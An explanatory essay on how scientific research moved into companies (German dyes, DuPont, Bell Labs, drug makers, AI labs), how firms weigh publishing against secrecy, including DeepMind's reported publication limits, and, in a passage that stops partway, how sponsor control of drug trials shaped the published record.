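# What happened to scientific fields when their core research moved inside companies

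## How research in chemistry, drugs, chips and AI moved into companies

Industrial research is scientific and engineering research that companies do with their own staff. It became organised in the German dye industry in the second half of the nineteenth century, and American electrical and chemical companies copied it after 1900. According to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022), US businesses spent nearly $90 billion on basic and applied research in 2020, close to half of the country's total. That figure excludes development, the work of turning existing knowledge into products, on which companies spend far more.

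In certain decades, companies have done the leading research in chemistry, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI), though they took over a different part of the work in each field. Much of this research took place in corporate laboratories, such as Bell Labs (part of the telephone company AT&T) and the Central Research department of the chemical company DuPont.

### Publish, patent or keep secret

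A company that discovers something can publish it, usually in a scientific journal, so that anyone can build on it. It can apply for a patent, which also makes the invention public but lets the owner, for a fixed term, stop others from using it or charge them for permission. Or it can keep the finding as a trade secret, which lasts until somebody leaks it or works it out independently.

Companies often put the same finding in both a paper and a patent, and either may leave out the know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make a method work. In the 1910s, for example, DuPont tried repeatedly to make viscose rayon from British patents and failed. It began production only through a joint venture with Courtauld, the British firm that had the know-how, as Arora, Belenzon and colleagues recount in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2019).

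Publishing helps a company keep its staff in touch with outside scientists, recruit researchers who want to publish, and impress customers, investors and regulators. But rivals read the papers too. When others use a company's research without paying for it, economists call this a spillover, and spillovers are why markets left to themselves fund too little research. Suppose a project costs $10 million, would earn the company $6 million, and would be worth another $20 million to everyone who copied the result. Society would gain $16 million overall, but the company would lose $4 million, so it doesn't start the project. Patents reduce this problem for inventions, but much less for scientific results, which are hard to protect by law.

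### Dyes, then polymers

BASF, a German dye maker, at first used its chemists to run production. In 1868 it appointed Heinrich Caro as its first head of research, and by 1869 he and two Berlin professors, Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann, had synthesised alizarin, the red dye found in madder root. BASF's *1868 / In-house Research* describes the dye as the firm's first worldwide success. Several of the larger dye companies set up their own research organisations between 1877 and 1883.

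German firms held about half of the world's synthetic dye industry by 1870 and about 85 per cent in 1900, according to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008). In that article, the management scholar Johann Peter Murmann points out that raw materials and home markets cannot explain this dominance, since Britain and the United States had more of both. But German universities trained large numbers of organic chemists, so industrial research began alongside strong academic science.

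American companies began doing their own research when the country's science was still weak. General Electric (GE) opened its laboratory in 1900, when German chemists were already inventing rivals to its light bulb, and DuPont opened one in 1903. By 1930 DuPont's research budget was $5.5 million, more than those of the universities of Chicago and California, the two largest academic spenders, combined. Wallace Carothers left Harvard for DuPont because the company offered him more research time and better equipment, and he invented nylon there. In the 1960s DuPont's central unit published more papers in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than MIT and Caltech combined.

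### Drugs

Until the 1960s, drug companies found new products largely by screening compounds more or less at random. Advances in biology then allowed them to look for compounds that acted on specific targets. At Merck in the 1970s, screening had produced a cholesterol drug, halofenate, which was already being tested in patients. Roy Vagelos, the new head of the laboratories, distrusted it because it did not seem to block any of the enzymes that make cholesterol and had poorly understood side effects. He gave priority instead to a group recently hired from Washington University, who were looking for a compound to block the enzyme that controls the rate of cholesterol production. In 1978 they found a soil microorganism that produced such a compound. The resulting drug, lovastatin, won approval in 1987.

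Public money pays for much of the biology behind drug development. Federal funding through the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015. Companies run most of the clinical trials of their own products, so they hold more of the evidence on whether a product works than of the underlying science. In a shorter article, also called *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, Arora and Belenzon (2023) use the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines to illustrate this division of work. University of Pennsylvania researchers did some of the founding science, start-ups such as BioNTech and Moderna worked out how to deliver mRNA safely, and Pfizer tested, made and distributed a vaccine.

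### Chips

Physicists at Purdue University, GE and elsewhere had been trying since the early 1940s to build electronics out of solid materials. Bell Labs succeeded in late 1947 with the transistor, which every modern chip depends on. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the lab's mix of specialists. Metallurgists in AT&T's manufacturing arm had learned to purify semiconductors and add controlled impurities while making radar parts during World War II, and Bell Labs could team such metallurgists with physicists and chemists. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates.

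The technology spread beyond AT&T, which had to license its patents under a 1956 antitrust settlement. Smaller firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed improved versions and overtook AT&T. The most advanced work remained inside companies, and the most advanced manufacturing has become concentrated in very few of them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC now makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index.

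### AI

The same chapter has the most quoted figure on AI's move into companies, which is that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Academia produced one, and the rest came from collaborations and other organisations. The research group Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by hand, based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, so the count doesn't cover every model. It also doesn't measure who does AI research in general. Academia still accounted for most of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, at 68.1 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for industry.

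Scale explains much of AI research's move into companies. By 2018 Google employed more than 1,700 AI researchers and could train image models on an internal collection of 300 million pictures, while one of the largest public collections from a university held about a million. Developers have since disclosed less about their models. In 2020 about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four.

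Frank Neffke, who worked on a study of 1.6 million historical patents, compares today's AI laboratories with Bell Labs in Harvard Growth Lab's *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026). The comparison seems right about where breakthroughs happen, but it fits less well on openness. Companies also led the work on lasers in 1963, and industrial scientists wrote 71 per cent of American journal papers on the subject that year.

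### Entering research and leaving it

Complaints about company science tend to confuse two opposite changes. Sometimes frontier research moves into companies, as polymer chemistry did in the 1920s and AI did in the 2010s, and outsiders may lose sight of it. Companies also sometimes give up research, and people worry that nobody else will do that kind of work. The two changes can look alike from outside because either can reduce the number of papers with a company address.

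The best measurements are of companies giving up research. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) matched more than 4,000 listed American companies that had R&D spending and at least one patent to 452,297 scientific papers with a company employee among the authors. Between 1980 and 2006, publications per firm fell by about 20 per cent a decade. Part of the fall came from new firms that had never published much, but publications also fell when the same firms were followed over time. The drop was again about 20 per cent a decade among firms that published at all, and about 25 per cent among those already publishing in the early 1980s. Nearly all of it was in the better journals, with papers in the top quarter by impact factor falling by more than 30 per cent while the bottom quarter hardly changed. Meanwhile, patents per firm roughly doubled.

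Research fell from about 30 per cent of American business spending on research and development in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. The amount spent on research rose in the 1980s and then barely grew between 1990 and 2010. Its share fell mainly because companies as a group stopped expanding research while their total spending on research and development kept growing.

DuPont's scientists published 749 papers in 1994 and 245 in 2015. In 2016, under pressure from the activist investor Nelson Peltz, the company closed Central Research as a research unit and merged it with engineering. Arora and Belenzon report that DuPont's US patents rose over roughly the same period, from about 1,600 a year to nearly 3,500. That rise should be treated with some caution, because Arora and colleagues also averaged DuPont's output by decade, matching company names to patent records, and found 506 patents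 a year in the 1990s and 475 in the 2000s. Their averages for papers did fall, from 762 a year to 423. Bell Labs went to a new company, Lucent, in 1996, and Lucent's papers fell from 1,421 a year in the 1990s to 748 in the 2000s.

These companies could have been doing as much research as before and publishing less of it. Incentives can have this effect, as IBM shows. In 1989 it began requiring its scientists to earn 25 to 50 per cent of their reward points through patents, and its patenting rose sharply while its minor technical disclosures fell. Arora and colleagues tested the idea indirectly on the whole sample. If publishing had only become harder, firms' existing scientific reputations should have become more valuable, because they would be harder to rebuild. Yet the value that stock markets and corporate buyers put on a firm's accumulated publications fell. Together with the spending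 data, which do not depend on papers, this makes a real retreat from research the more likely explanation, though the study does not rule out growing secrecy.

In the life sciences, the ratio of papers to patents per firm rose from about one in the 1980s to between three and five, while in computing and electronics it more than halved. Patents protect drugs unusually well, so drug companies risk less by publishing, and papers help them persuade regulators and prescribing doctors. A company that publishes to convince doctors doesn't choose its papers as a university would, which is a reason to read the drug industry's large output with some care.

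### Why companies took research up, and why they dropped it

The most systematic evidence on the rise of corporate research comes from Arora and colleagues, whose study covers 466 American firms from 1926 to 1940. Firms that cited scientific articles in their patents published nearly 38 times as much as those that did not. The firms that invested in research were large, held big shares of concentrated markets, and relied on sciences in which American universities trailed European ones. In electrical engineering, for example, no leading American university produced more than two doctorates a year until the 1930s. When GE wanted to know why its bulbs blackened, Irving Langmuir, a chemist with a German doctorate, had to work out the surface chemistry himself. He found that the filament was evaporating, which meant that a better vacuum would not help, so he filled the bulb with inert gas.

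In a simple model of this reasoning, a company that plans an amount *d* of innovation pays φ(*r*, *u*) for each unit, or φ(*r*, *u*) × *d* in all, where *r* is the company's own research and *u* is publicly available science. More of either lowers φ. Extra research saves money on every unit of innovation, so it is worth most to the company planning the most innovation, typically the market leader. University science may make company research more productive, or it may replace it. In the final version of their study, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) conclude that it was a replacement in the 1920s and 1930s, when companies did research to make up for weak universities. They acknowledge in the earlier version that their results are associations, with no outside event to separate cause from effect. The German dye firms had access to strong universities and do not fit the pattern, so it is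 safer to treat this as an account of America.

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2019), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, argue roughly that universities first made large company laboratories possible by training their scientists, then became a substitute for them by supporting start-ups whose inventions companies could buy. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, add that many post-war laboratories had existed mainly to absorb outside discoveries. These laboratories lost much of their purpose once universities and start-ups began to commercialise those discoveries themselves.

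Rivals also became quicker to build on a company's research. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, contrasted xerography with high-temperature superconductors. Xerox commercialised xerography in 1950 and had it almost to itself for two decades, whereas other groups were making important further discoveries within weeks of IBM's Zurich laboratory announcing its superconductors in 1987. Patent citations show something similar on a larger scale. Between 1985 and 2015, rivals' patents came to cite a company's papers faster than the company's own patents did.

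Other explanations are plausible but have less evidence behind them, and nobody has cleanly separated the causes. Product competition grew. Investors pressed companies to focus on fewer lines of business, which left fewer ways to use unexpected research results. Looser antitrust enforcement from the 1980s made it easier for companies to grow by buying other firms. During the Cold War, a company that won a government research contract could often expect to get the production contract too, but that link weakened.

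### What the retreat cost

In an interview for Fuqua School of Business' *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, Arora says that the companies were mostly acting rationally, but he and his co-authors think the wider economy lost something. A large laboratory could apply several disciplines and expensive equipment to one practical problem, as Bell Labs did with the transistor, and others often benefited. Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory developed the personal computer with a graphical interface, but Apple and Microsoft made the money. Company science also seems more likely to be put to practical use. Large firms wrote 12 per cent of the papers at five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2018, but 32 per cent of those cited in patents. Some of that gap may exist because companies choose problems with uses in mind.

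Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, report that patents now draw less on novel science, and that the drop correlates with large firms' withdrawal from publishing, above all in the physical sciences. Start-ups backed by venture capital made up for it in the life sciences and information technology, but neither they nor large firms did so in chemicals and materials, where DuPont had worked. The evidence is only a correlation, but it casts doubt on the view that a field is better off once companies leave.

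### Scrutiny, replication and training

Companies have done frontier research well, and sometimes in public, so whether they should do it at all is the wrong question. But wherever they lead a field, people outside depend on them in ways that raise three narrower questions.

Independent scrutiny of a company's claims must come from people it neither employs nor can silence. It is hardest when the company also holds the evidence, as drug makers do with their trial data.

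Research done inside companies can be hard for outsiders to replicate, which means repeating a study with new measurements to see whether the result is the same. DuPont could not make rayon from published patents, and a university laboratory today lacks both the code and the computers used to train most leading AI models.

Companies can recruit trained researchers only as long as universities can teach the subject. Langmuir, for example, learned his chemistry at Göttingen before GE hired him. Teaching gets harder for universities when the data, the machines and the best researchers are all in companies.

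## How a company decides what research to publish

Outsiders can check, repeat or teach a company's research only if they know about it, and they usually learn about it from a paper the company published. No law requires companies to publish most kinds of research, so a company weighs what it would gain from a paper against what it would give away. Nobody can measure either exactly, but the comparison explains much of why some corporate laboratories have been so open and others so closed.

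### The comparison

A paper can make hiring easier (*H*) and improve the company's reputation (*R*). People outside the company may also improve the published method, and the company can then use their improvements (*I*). Publishing a result also prevents rivals from patenting it later (*B*), because patent offices grant patents only for what is new.

The cost is what the company loses through its rivals' gains, which is usually less than the gains themselves. A firm in another market can profit hugely from a paper without taking a single sale from the company that wrote it. So let *G* be what the result is worth to other firms, and *s* the share of that gain which comes out of the company's own profits. A company that cares only about profit publishes when

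*H* + *R* + *I* + *B* > *s* × *G*

Suppose a chemical company finds a better catalyst (all figures are invented). Publishing would bring it $7 million in benefits: $3 million from easier hiring, $1 million from a better reputation, $2 million from other people's improvements and $1 million from blocking rivals' patents. Other firms would gain $30 million from the catalyst, but most of them sell different products, so only 10 per cent of their gain, $3 million, would come at the company's expense. The company therefore publishes and ends up $4 million better off.

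If the other firms are closer rivals that sell the same product to the same customers, *s* rises to 40 per cent. Publishing the same catalyst still brings $7 million in benefits but now costs $12 million, so the company would lose $5 million by publishing and keeps the catalyst secret. It does so whenever *s* is above 7/30, or about 23 per cent.

*G* should include only what rivals gain beyond what they would have learned anyway. If they would work out the result within months, or hire somebody who knows it, secrecy protects little. A company can also lower *G* and keep most of the credit by publishing the result without the know-how. This is one reason the number of papers is a poor measure of how much outsiders can use.

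### What scientists give up in order to publish

Hiring is the benefit with the most direct evidence. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999; final version 2004) asked biologists who were finishing a job search about every offer they had received. A difference in pay between two offers to the same person cannot come from a difference in ability. Comparing the pay of scientists already in jobs would be misleading, because the best ones tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, which hides any pay they give up for that freedom.

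Stern collected 223 job offers made to 107 biologists between June 1998 and June 1999, and analysed the 166 research offers that went to 66 people with more than one such offer. Firms that allowed publishing offered the same scientist a salary about 25 per cent lower than firms that didn't. The average salary offered was a little over $60,000, so the difference was roughly $15,000 a year. The discount remained when Stern excluded university jobs and accounted for bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects.

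This discount may understate how much scientists care. Companies that take part in open science can also hear of discoveries earlier, become more productive and pay their staff more as a result. Stern could observe only the combined effect on salaries.

The widely cited 25 per cent figure is uncertain. More than nine in ten of the offers allowed publishing, and the salary analysis used 123 offers, so the estimate depends on roughly a dozen that did not allow it. Stern also describes the result as a 25 per cent premium where firms forbid publishing, which would mean a 20 per cent discount where they allow it. The biologists' rankings of their offers are consistent with a discount. Of the 53 who ranked them, only 16 rated the best-paid job highest for freedom to choose projects, whereas a little over 20 would be expected by chance.

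A laboratory with 200 such scientists would save about $3 million a year. The saving would depend on its reputation for letting people publish rather than on any single paper. A company can therefore hold back its few most valuable results and keep most of the saving, as long as its researchers still expect to publish the rest.

### What rivals take

Publishing can also help a company's rivals, but this is harder to observe because firms rarely announce what they have copied. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, used patents to study this, since patents cite the scientific papers they draw on. They counted a citation to a company's paper as internal use if it came from the company's own patent and as a spillover if it came from another company's.

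In a longer draft, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) add a rival to the idea that research makes a company's own innovation cheaper. The rival does no research, but some of the company's leaks and makes the rival's innovation cheaper as well. The company should do more research for as long as

saving on its own innovation > price of the research + profit lost because the rival innovates more.

In this model, the company chooses how much research to do but not whether to publish it, because its research leaks whatever it does. More leakage always makes the company less valuable, but it doesn't always lead the company to do less research. A stronger rival can sometimes push a company to innovate more, which makes its own research more valuable to it. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the authors turned to data.

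The study followed 3,807 listed American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 2015, all with at least one patent and some spending on research and development. These companies had about 1.3 million patents and 800,000 scientific papers. The study weighted each outside citation by how far the two companies' sales overlapped, so a direct competitor counted for more than a firm in another business. To check whether citations reflect real use, the study compared them with a 1994 survey of laboratory directors. Companies whose patents cited other firms' papers more often had also rated other firms' research as more useful to them.

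A company's papers were associated with a higher stock market value, more so when its own patents used them and less so when rivals' patents did. Companies also published more when they used their own science and less when rivals were using it. Citations by rivals were associated with a lower value, which suggests that they did not mainly advertise the quality of a company's research, since that should have raised its value.

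Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A field that suddenly looks promising will attract both more papers from a company and more patents from its rivals, which could hide the damage from spillovers. To address this, they also used state tax credits for research, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to how promising the science is. This helps, but the method works fully only if the credits affect the company solely through its rivals' patents.

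Two of the simpler counts in the draft fit the inequality well. Among companies with at least one cited paper, outside patents cited a company's papers an average of 8.6 times a year, while its own patents cited them 3.9 times. Weighting the outside citations by how closely the firms competed lowers the 8.6 to 3.1, so much of the outside use did the publishing company little harm. But papers cited by a company's own patents attracted 1.1 outside citations each, compared with 0.1 for the rest, so the research most useful to a company is also the research that others most want.

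Only 734 of the 2,781 companies that published ever cited their own papers in a patent. The others must have had different reasons to publish, such as recruitment, or used their science in ways that don't show up in patent citations.

Rivals' citations of companies' research have also grown much more than companies' citations of their own research. In a chart that Arora and colleagues published in 2023, which adjusts for the numbers of patents and papers, both start at about the same low level in 1985. By 2015, rivals' citations had risen roughly tenfold and companies' self-citations roughly fivefold. Changes in citing habits could explain part of both increases, but they would not easily explain why rivals' citations rose more.

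Two of the same authors had earlier taken the opposite view. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) found no evidence that companies were finding it harder to keep the benefits of their science, and argued that stronger patent and copyright laws had probably made it easier. The later study is more convincing on this point because it directly measures rivals' use of a company's research.

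### Why Bell Labs could afford to be open

For most of its history, Bell Labs had an unusually small *s*. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, and regulators let it recover much of the cost of research through telephone charges. Its local telephone companies paid it a fee based on their revenue, and part of that fee funded Bell Labs. A rival could learn a lot from a Bell Labs paper but still couldn't take AT&T's subscribers. AT&T also bought large quantities of equipment and components, so it benefited whenever others learned to make them better.

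Bell Labs went as far as teaching other companies to make the transistor, though it first kept the device secret. Its lawyers prepared patents between the invention in December 1947 and the announcement in June 1948. In April 1952 it held a course lasting more than a week for engineers from about 40 companies, including Texas Instruments, that had each paid $25,000 in advance royalties for a licence. The engineers heard lectures on how to make transistors and visited the factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, was producing them. Bell Labs then printed the lectures in volumes that engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

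The licensees needed this teaching because the 1948 announcement did not contain nearly enough information to build a working product. As Arora and colleagues point out, the transistor would not have succeeded commercially without other Bell Labs work on materials. Gordon Teal and Ernest Buehler had found a way to pull crystals with the right electrical junctions. William Pfann had invented zone refining, which purifies a material by moving a melted section along a bar so that the impurities travel with the melt. By teaching these methods, Bell Labs greatly increased what rivals gained.

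AT&T had several reasons to do this. One was the improvements it could expect in return. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, later said that if the device was as important as they thought, they could neither keep it to themselves nor make all the technical contributions on their own. The armed forces wanted more than one supplier. And in 1949 the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, so hoarding the most important invention in electronics would have been a gift to the government's lawyers. (That case ended in the 1956 settlement.)

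The monopoly was only part of the explanation. Companies in more competitive markets also published a lot in the 1960s, as the laser papers show, and AT&T's lawyers and military customers mattered too. Still, protection from rivals seems to have made corporate research more attractive in general, which fits what Arora and colleagues found about interwar firms in concentrated markets.

### After the break-up of AT&T

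On 1 January 1984, under the settlement of a later antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. It kept Bell Labs but lost the fees those companies had paid towards research, and some of the staff moved to Bellcore, a new laboratory owned jointly by the local companies. MCI and Sprint were now competing with AT&T for long-distance calls, and the local companies could buy equipment from anybody. So *s* rose while the protected income shrank.

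The commercial risk of publishing rose again in 1996, when AT&T put its equipment business and most of Bell Labs into Lucent. Lucent had no income from telephone subscribers. It competed with firms such as Nortel and Ericsson to sell switches and optical equipment, often to the same customers, and a paper that helped Nortel could lose Lucent an order. Lucent's papers fell by almost half between the 1990s and the 2000s.

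Closer rivals can't explain all of that fall. The telecommunications market crashed after 2000, and Lucent shed most of its workforce through lay-offs and spin-offs. It also had to deal with fraud by its physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, which came to light in 2002. In 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, pulled out of basic physics, so at least some of the papers are missing because the company had stopped doing the research. Bell Labs is therefore better evidence that competition can shrink a company's research than that it makes a company hide what it finds.

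### AI companies and their close rivals

AI developers also have close rivals, but they can't respond by giving up research, because they need it to improve the product. They can still publish less of it.

Google has learned that spillovers from its published research can hurt it. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. OpenAI built its models on that design, and its product ChatGPT became a threat to Google's own business. In the inequality, both *G* and *s* turned out to be very large.

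In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's summary of the same report, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

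Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions a ban on papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models did worse than others, and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. These accounts all rely on one newspaper report with mostly unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another.

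Delaying publication makes sense when a result loses its value quickly. In the catalyst example, with close rivals and *s* at 40 per cent, publishing at once would lose the company $5 million. If the rivals have worked out half of the result themselves after six months, *G* might fall from $30 million to $15 million, and the benefits of publishing only from $7 million to $6.5 million. Publishing at that point would cost the company $6 million and leave it $0.5 million ahead.

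Adding reviewers can reduce the number of papers a company publishes, even if nobody orders a reduction. If three people must approve each paper, and each independently approves four in five, only about half the papers are approved by all three.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would still release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily. Iris.ai builds AI tools for scientists and stands to gain from other companies' free research, so she is hardly neutral. AlphaFold may also be the wrong example, because most of its users don't compete with Google in advertising or computing services, where Google makes its money. Google's parent company does, however, own a drug-discovery business, Isomorphic Labs. Under the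 inequality, DeepMind should stop publishing work on language models first.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of empirical papers with a company author has dropped since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The papers that companies still publish have become better documented, and one explanation it offers is that companies release code and data once these no longer give them an edge. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks at papers that companies and universities wrote together. Those with a first author from a company increased between 2017 and 2021 and have decreased since.

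Publishing may also do less for a company's reputation than it used to. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14 per cent since 2020, while other researchers have engaged more with those papers. It suggests that large technology companies no longer need the top conferences to get noticed. A conference paper adds less to a company's visibility when its product has hundreds of millions of users or many researchers read its blog posts.

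Companies may publish fewer papers because they are doing less research or because they are keeping more of it secret. The wider decline in corporate papers after 1980 mostly reflected less research. Arora and colleagues saw one sign of this in the fact that papers fell less in applied journals, where commercially valuable findings tend to appear, than in basic ones. In AI, secrecy is the better explanation, because the reported restrictions fall on the most commercially valuable work, which developers are plainly still doing.

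Newer companies are harder to judge. In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis's group looked at the scientific publications of 317 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion each, and OpenAI had the most citations. The study excludes Google and Meta, which are among the largest corporate publishers in AI. It also counts only papers whose first or last author is a company employee, so it misses many joint papers with universities. Total citations also favour companies with a few famous early papers, whatever they publish now.

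The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team of academic researchers, measures disclosure more directly. It scores developers out of 100 on what they make public about how they build their main models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new questions and companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying, so disclosure probably helps its reputation more than it would help Midjourney's.

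### Whether secrecy costs DeepMind its researchers

If Stern's result applies to AI, a company that restricts publishing should have to pay its researchers more or lose some of them. DeepMind has been losing researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks staff movements. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Over roughly the same period its share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent to 18.6 per cent. Zeki used public information to compile its data on 20,900 people at ten companies, and may have missed some staff.

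Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says the losses coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing suggests a link, but other factors may also have contributed. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their stock market listings, and falling morale. Some researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) also reports three missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and a staff revolt over defence work.

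Where researchers went after leaving DeepMind also casts some doubt on the idea that they left to publish more freely. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish freely seem unlikely to choose Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither discloses much about how it trains its leading models. Some of the best-known leavers founded companies, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and they may well have wanted more freedom in their research. For the rest, pay and the chance to work at a lab that was ahead of its rivals look like stronger reasons than publishing.

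These departures also weaken the case for secrecy. Researchers who move to a rival can't lawfully take documents, but they take their experience of what worked and what failed. If strict publication rules contribute even slightly to people leaving, they may help competitors get the knowledge DeepMind is trying to protect.

### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Some AI research should stay unpublished. A paper might describe a reliable way to strip the safeguards from a model anyone can download, or show that a model can help with a step in making a biological weapon. The inequality doesn't account for these dangers, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company and its rivals. A company that followed it strictly would sometimes publish research it should withhold.

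Withholding research for security also protects a company's lead, so security can serve as an excuse. OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is a fairly clear example of withholding for safety. In February 2019 the company held back the largest version, saying that people could use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods. It cited competition and safety together in a single sentence, so readers can't tell how much each reason mattered.

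An outsider can learn something from what a company withholds. Security can justify withholding the working details of an attack, but not a comparison in which the company's own model came second. The weakest areas in the 2025 transparency index included training data, computing power, and the models' use and effects. Details of computing power might help a rival and, less plausibly, an attacker. Usage statistics would help an attacker very little. Companies have a further motive to withhold training data, because copyright owners can sue over what they find in it.

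A company that withholds a dangerous result because it worries about misuse can still show it to a government agency, to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, or to the maker of the affected product. If the company refuses all of them and then sells the same method to customers, safety is unlikely to be why it didn't publish.

Timing also helps distinguish security delays from commercial ones. Researchers who find flaws in software commonly tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, to allow time for a repair. A delay for security should end when the flaw has a fix or the danger turns out to be small, as it did with GPT-2. DeepMind's six-month delay applied to papers it considered "strategic". A dangerous method doesn't become safe after six months unless somebody uses the time to build a defence, but it does become less valuable to competitors. The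 unpublished work on OpenAI's weaknesses could have been held back for either reason. Telling OpenAI and waiting for a fix would be normal security practice, but withholding the paper permanently would not.

Many cases will stay ambiguous, because a cheaper way to train a powerful model helps both competitors and criminals. Applying these tests also requires information about unpublished papers. A company could provide it by reporting how many papers it held back, why and for how long, without revealing their contents. Otherwise outsiders depend on staff who talk to newspapers, which is how they learned of DeepMind's rules.

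## How company control of drug trials changed the published record

Outsiders can rarely count the studies a company decided not to publish, but drug trials are an exception. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all the trials it ran to support the application, including those that failed. Researchers can compare the FDA's files with the medical journals to find results that were never published.

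Companies run most of these trials because few others can afford to. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on planning trials, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a company-funded phase 3 trial, a large trial that is normally the last before approval. Trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. The company that pays for a trial, known as its sponsor, usually also plans it and controls the data.

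### What a sponsor can choose

A sponsor decides what to compare its drug with. Beating a placebo (a dummy pill) is easier than beating a good rival drug. If the sponsor uses a rival drug, it can pick a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause extra side effects.

The company also decides what to measure. Researchers in a depression trial can score patients on several scales, and each scale in several ways. If they run 20 independent tests on a useless drug, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one comes out positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To prevent this, researchers name a primary outcome in the protocol, the plan they write before the trial starts. This fails if the published article presents a different outcome as primary and readers never see the protocol.

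Once the results are in, the sponsor can publish them, leave them unpublished, or combine a failed trial with others in a single article. Its staff or hired writers can also make a weak result sound strong in the abstract, which is the only part many doctors read. Reporting side effects involves similar discretion, since somebody has to decide what to call each one and which are common enough to list.

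None of these choices requires false data, and each can have an honest reason. For example, a placebo is often the right comparison for a new drug. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, recommends that authors state exactly what the funder did, so that readers can judge the choice of comparison and the risk of selective reporting.

### Comparing the journals with the FDA's files

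*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared published trials with FDA files for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner had reviewed drugs for the FDA and knew what its files contained. Companies register their trials with the agency in advance, say how they will analyse them, and later hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the results. A company therefore can't change the outcome it measures or leave out a trial without the FDA noticing.

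The team collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Some reviews were on the agency's website, and colleagues had obtained others under the Freedom of Information Act. For each trial, the team recorded whether the FDA judged it positive on its planned primary outcome. They then searched databases and reference lists for a matching article, asked the company, and finally sent the company a certified letter with a deadline. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the team used the first comparison with placebo in the results as the primary outcome.

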